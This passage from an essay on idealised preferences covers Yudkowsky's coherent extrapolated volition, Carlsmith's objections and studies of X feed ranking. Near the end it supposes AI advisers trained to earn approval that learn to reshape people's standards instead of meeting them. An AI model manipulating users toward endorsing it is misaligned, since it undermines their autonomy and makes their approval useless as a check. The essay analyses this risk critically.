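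The AI sets the hatred aside because Fred wishes he didn't have it, not because of any new fact about Steve. So Fred's second-order desires determine how the AI improves him. Other idealisers choose the improvements themselves, and then have to explain why Nora+ should keep Nora's patience and lose her temper. Yudkowsky can answer that Nora wants this, but that answer works only if second-order desires have an authority that Watson doubted they could have.

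He also asks what we would want if we "had grown up farther together". The AI should predict how people would influence one another rather than what each would become alone in a padded cell, partly because other people's company can make us kinder. It might leave out influences that people would rather do without.

The last clauses apply people's wishes to the procedure itself. The AI would first work out which of Fred's desires he wants it to count, and then what he wants. His wish to be rid of his hatred would therefore count against the hatred at both steps. The AI could also rewrite the procedure, or replace it with something quite different, if people would want that.

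### What the AI would do about disagreement

Yudkowsky calls a person's volition spread out if the AI can't predict it, and muddled if it conflicts with itself, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree with it, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

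The AI would act where many people's volitions strongly agreed, taking into account how strong and clear their preferences were as well as how many people held them. If 60 per cent of humanity had a weak, muddled preference and 10 per cent had a strong, clear one against it, the 10 per cent might prevail. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the essay he is less sure that rules like these belong in the AI's starting instructions, because they might make it too hard for people to change the procedure.

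Yudkowsky expects that knowledge would remove many disagreements. He also thinks hostile wishes tend to cancel out, because two nations that hate each other want opposite things, while Gandhi's goodwill towards everyone adds to other people's. If people's volitions still didn't agree, he would accept that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense, and the AI would shut down safely instead of guessing.

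Arbital is more optimistic about helping people whose preferences conflict. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer her all three at once and see which she picks, or work out which she would enjoy most. He could also ask what she would want him to do once she knew her preferences were circular. These methods might select different toppings, which hardly matters with pizza, but it would matter if they gave different answers about whether Nora should be frank or gentle.

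For disagreements between people, Arbital suggests a kind of parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Each delegate can use more of her influence on the questions she cares about most, so a few people who strongly object to hurting animals could protect them if most others hardly cared. But any bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to a version in which failure would give each person an equal chance of becoming dictator.

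Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell. If an ordinary person rates a good future at 1, nothing at all at 0 and hell at −100, then a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of the good future and a 1 per cent chance of hell is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to her. She would be slightly better off accepting a future she rates at 0, so the 1 per cent could demand almost everything in return for doing no harm.

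Most people's idealised selves might also be selfish. Yudkowsky admits that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refuses to rule this out with a list of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. He would let a "Last Judge" look at the outcome and switch the AI off, but not edit the outcome. Arbital suggests that the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors might veto the first result. The AI would then try again, leaving out the parts of people that would use unchecked power without caring about others. This seems a sensible precaution, but it gives up the idea that people's own wishes should decide how the AI improves them.

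### A wished-for self who is harsher

The clause about wished-for selves looks safe in Fred's case because he wishes he were kinder, but Helen, a landlady, wishes she were harder. When tenants fall behind with the rent, she feels sorry for them and gives them another month. She thinks this is weakness, and she admires her mother, who would have evicted them within a week. If Helen were more the person she wishes she were, she would evict them too.

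Arbital describes this part of the proposal as better self-knowledge and, to some extent, greater self-control. It admits that self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which. The tenants have to leave if Helen's principles control her pity, but they stay, and she stops admiring her mother, if her pity controls her principles. Giving her more self-control won't settle this until somebody decides which part of her is the self and which needs controlling.

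Information may help, as it did with Fred, who kept his wish after learning that there are no beings of pure energy. Helen may believe that leniency only lets her tenants sink further into debt. If the AI predicts that she would stop wishing to be hard once she learned that most of them catch up, it can disregard the wish. But if she admires hardness for its own sake, she could still have the wish after learning this.

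The order of the improvements could also matter. If the AI first informs the actual Helen, what happens to families after an eviction may move her so much that she no longer wants to be like her mother. If it first makes her as hard as she wishes to be, she may learn the same facts and not care. Yudkowsky would let the AI try a second order if the first didn't lead people to agree. But both orders might lead to agreement, or neither might, so agreement doesn't show that an order is the right one for Helen.

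Trusting short extrapolations of a person's preferences more than long ones does not help either. Helen would readily agree that a better version of herself would evict the tenants, but she might need years of argument to see her softness as a virtue. An AI that favoured short extrapolations would therefore be more confident of the harsh answer.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that the AI would also consult Helen's tenants, whose volitions would count against the eviction. This may well save the tenants, but it doesn't show that Helen would, on reflection, want them to stay. Yudkowsky suspects that most people have some wish to be better, but admits that this is only an intuition. Even if he is right, people disagree about what being better involves. Huck wanted to be good, and thought that a better boy would have turned Jim in.

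### Carlsmith's objections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has been drawn to idealised preference accounts but doubts that they can supply an authoritative standard of value. He asks who chooses the method of idealisation. If the person's actual attitudes determine it, her attitudes about procedure gain an unjustified authority over her other attitudes. Suppose Helen approves of making her values consistent, then finds that this would require her to stop caring about an old tenant she is fond of. She could give up the fondness, or she could decide that consistency isn't worth losing it. Her approval of a method is one more attitude, and Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why it should always override her attachment to a particular person.

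If we instead use her idealised attitudes to choose the method, the account is circular, because we must already have idealised Helen by some method to find out how her idealised self would want her to be idealised. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one the best voting procedure would select. Requiring the idealised person to approve of the method doesn't help much, because a man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may be very glad of the brainwashing.

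Yudkowsky saw part of this problem in 2004. He wrote that the AI can't ask how a person would define wisdom if she were wiser, but it can ask how she would define it if she knew more and thought faster, and then ask the improved person again. This avoids defining wisdom in terms of itself by starting from the actual person, but Yudkowsky has chosen the first two improvements for her.

Carlsmith worries that idealised preferences may be indeterminate, because reasonable methods of idealising may give different results. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may regard it as brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had opened his eyes. It is unclear whether his ideal self should read it. A person's ideal self, given full information, might also be hard to recognise. Carlsmith pictures a version of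 himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who would rather fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines than with happy puppies, and who can't explain why. The actual Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has understood something wonderful or gone mad.

Carlsmith's last objection is that the account makes people too passive. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has full information. The theory tells her to do whatever she would do in exactly her situation, so at some point she has to choose rather than predict her own choice. One of Carlsmith's friends was upset to think that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, however it came about.

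Yudkowsky partly agrees with this. He says that coherent extrapolated volition has "no moral authority", and that he would have no duty to change his opinions if its conclusions differed from them. He wants people to invent their own philosophies instead of asking the AI for answers. Carlsmith's friend can ignore an imaginary Voldemort, but nobody could ignore an AI that was already changing the world on humanity's behalf. The programmers have given the AI's conclusions authority over what happens to Helen, even if those conclusions have no authority over what she thinks. That needs a justification, and Yudkowsky's is mainly that any other starting point would give the programmers more power over everyone else.

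Carlsmith accepts as reasonable the reply that a person might improve herself in small steps, each approved by her previous self. Helen might begin by getting some sleep and finding out what happens to evicted tenants, and then let the rested, informed Helen decide what to do next. She would have good reason to trust that later self more than her present one, even if nothing proved that the final result was uniquely right. For humanity, the early steps might include removing the dangers and conflicts that leave people no time to think.

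The reply works best for the first few steps, which correct obvious problems. A long series can drift even if every step looks safe. If each step has an independent 95 per cent chance of preserving what Helen most cares about, the chance that it survives twenty steps is only about 36 per cent. Helen's approval doesn't guarantee a good direction, because she could become slightly more hard-hearted each month and approve every time. Small steps still let her stop when she notices something she dislikes, which she couldn't do if the AI calculated the last step and acted on it at once.

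Yudkowsky is even more cautious about ordinary life. He thinks a person shouldn't act on a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating it and too fond of interfering.

### Ranking a feed by what people say they want

Social media companies already choose between acting on what people do and acting on what they say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Twitter (now X). Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or by spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

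In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension hid each person's page while it collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown her. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts she followed. She then read the tweets in random order and rated how angry, partisan and hostile they were, how they made her feel, and whether she wanted to see tweets like them.

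The effect sizes appear in a preprint of the same title by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023). The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They made readers feel worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Yet readers didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

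Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed from the tweets each user had said she most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the user's existing views.

Nobody used this third feed. The researchers assembled it afterwards from the tweets in the other two, as an exploratory analysis. So the experiment can't show whether people would have been happier with it after six months, or how it would have affected their opinions.

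The third feed also tests endorsement more than idealisation. A user who said which tweets she wanted had stopped to think about each one, but nobody had given her more information or helped her to reason. If she knew how rarely she read anything by her opponents, she might ask for more of it, or she might be happy without it. An idealiser would need to find out which, because asking people what they want shows only that many like to read people who agree with them.

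In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American X users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to judge which values the posts in their feeds expressed. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their own values (an average correlation of 0.30). But the algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed values they held less strongly (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

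Different kinds of engagement also suggested different values. For Democrats, the posts they reposted matched their stated values well (0.41), but the posts they replied to didn't (−0.07). People often reply to something because it annoys them, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm learns from angry replies to show people more of what they object to, but the study didn't test this causally. Its figures for personal engagement come from only 149 people who liked, reposted or replied to anything.

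This complicates the choice between what Martin, the ethicist, says about meat and what he orders. Following accounts and reposting on X are also behaviour, and they agree with what people say they value. A designer who wants to respect users' values could still use behaviour as evidence, while learning more from what users chose to follow or repost than from what provoked them.

### Whether the AI could produce the approval

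All these methods assume that a person's answers stay fixed for long enough to be useful. Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, repeated some questions over several sessions, and found that people sometimes changed their answers. Someone who favours the younger patient on Monday and the sicker one on Thursday may have thought it over, or she may have been tired. An AI that averaged her answers would ignore a real change of mind, and one that always used the latest answer might act on a careless one. The AI could instead ask for her reasons, or show her both answers and let her choose. Showing her both might help form her view, just as a counsellor might help Sandra decide what she really wants.

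One proposal is to judge an interaction with an AI by whether the person endorses it later. This improves on measuring engagement, because someone can spend an hour arguing online and later wish she hadn't. It also allows for people like Ruth, the music student, who can't say in advance exactly what they hope to learn. But the AI may have produced the endorsement, just as Deborah's decision to conceive produced her gladness about it, and an AI that talks to someone every day has many more chances to influence what she endorses.

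Suppose researchers randomly give people one of two AI advisers for a year. One encourages them to be ambitious and the other to be content with what they have. At the end, 80 per cent of each group say their adviser changed them for the better. These answers can't show which adviser was better, because each group is judging by values that its own adviser encouraged. If developers also trained the advisers to earn approval, the advisers might learn to change people's standards whenever that was easier than meeting them.

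Yudkowsky's AI would avoid some of this by working out what people would want without talking them into it. He thought that even showing them its reasoning might do harm. Arbital likewise rejects predicting what people will think in a thousand years and acting on that, partly because the AI would affect what they came to think. But a simulated Fred can be led astray too. If the order in which he learns things affects what he ends up wanting, whoever sets the order influences the result, and the real Fred never gets a chance to object.

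A better safeguard is to ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept. Ruth can say that she doesn't want an AI to flatter her into liking quartets, and afterwards she can check a record of what the AI did to see whether it complied. Her approval would then rest on a standard she had before the AI began to influence her. Helen could use the same safeguard to ask for help in becoming harder, and an AI that kept to her terms would give it.
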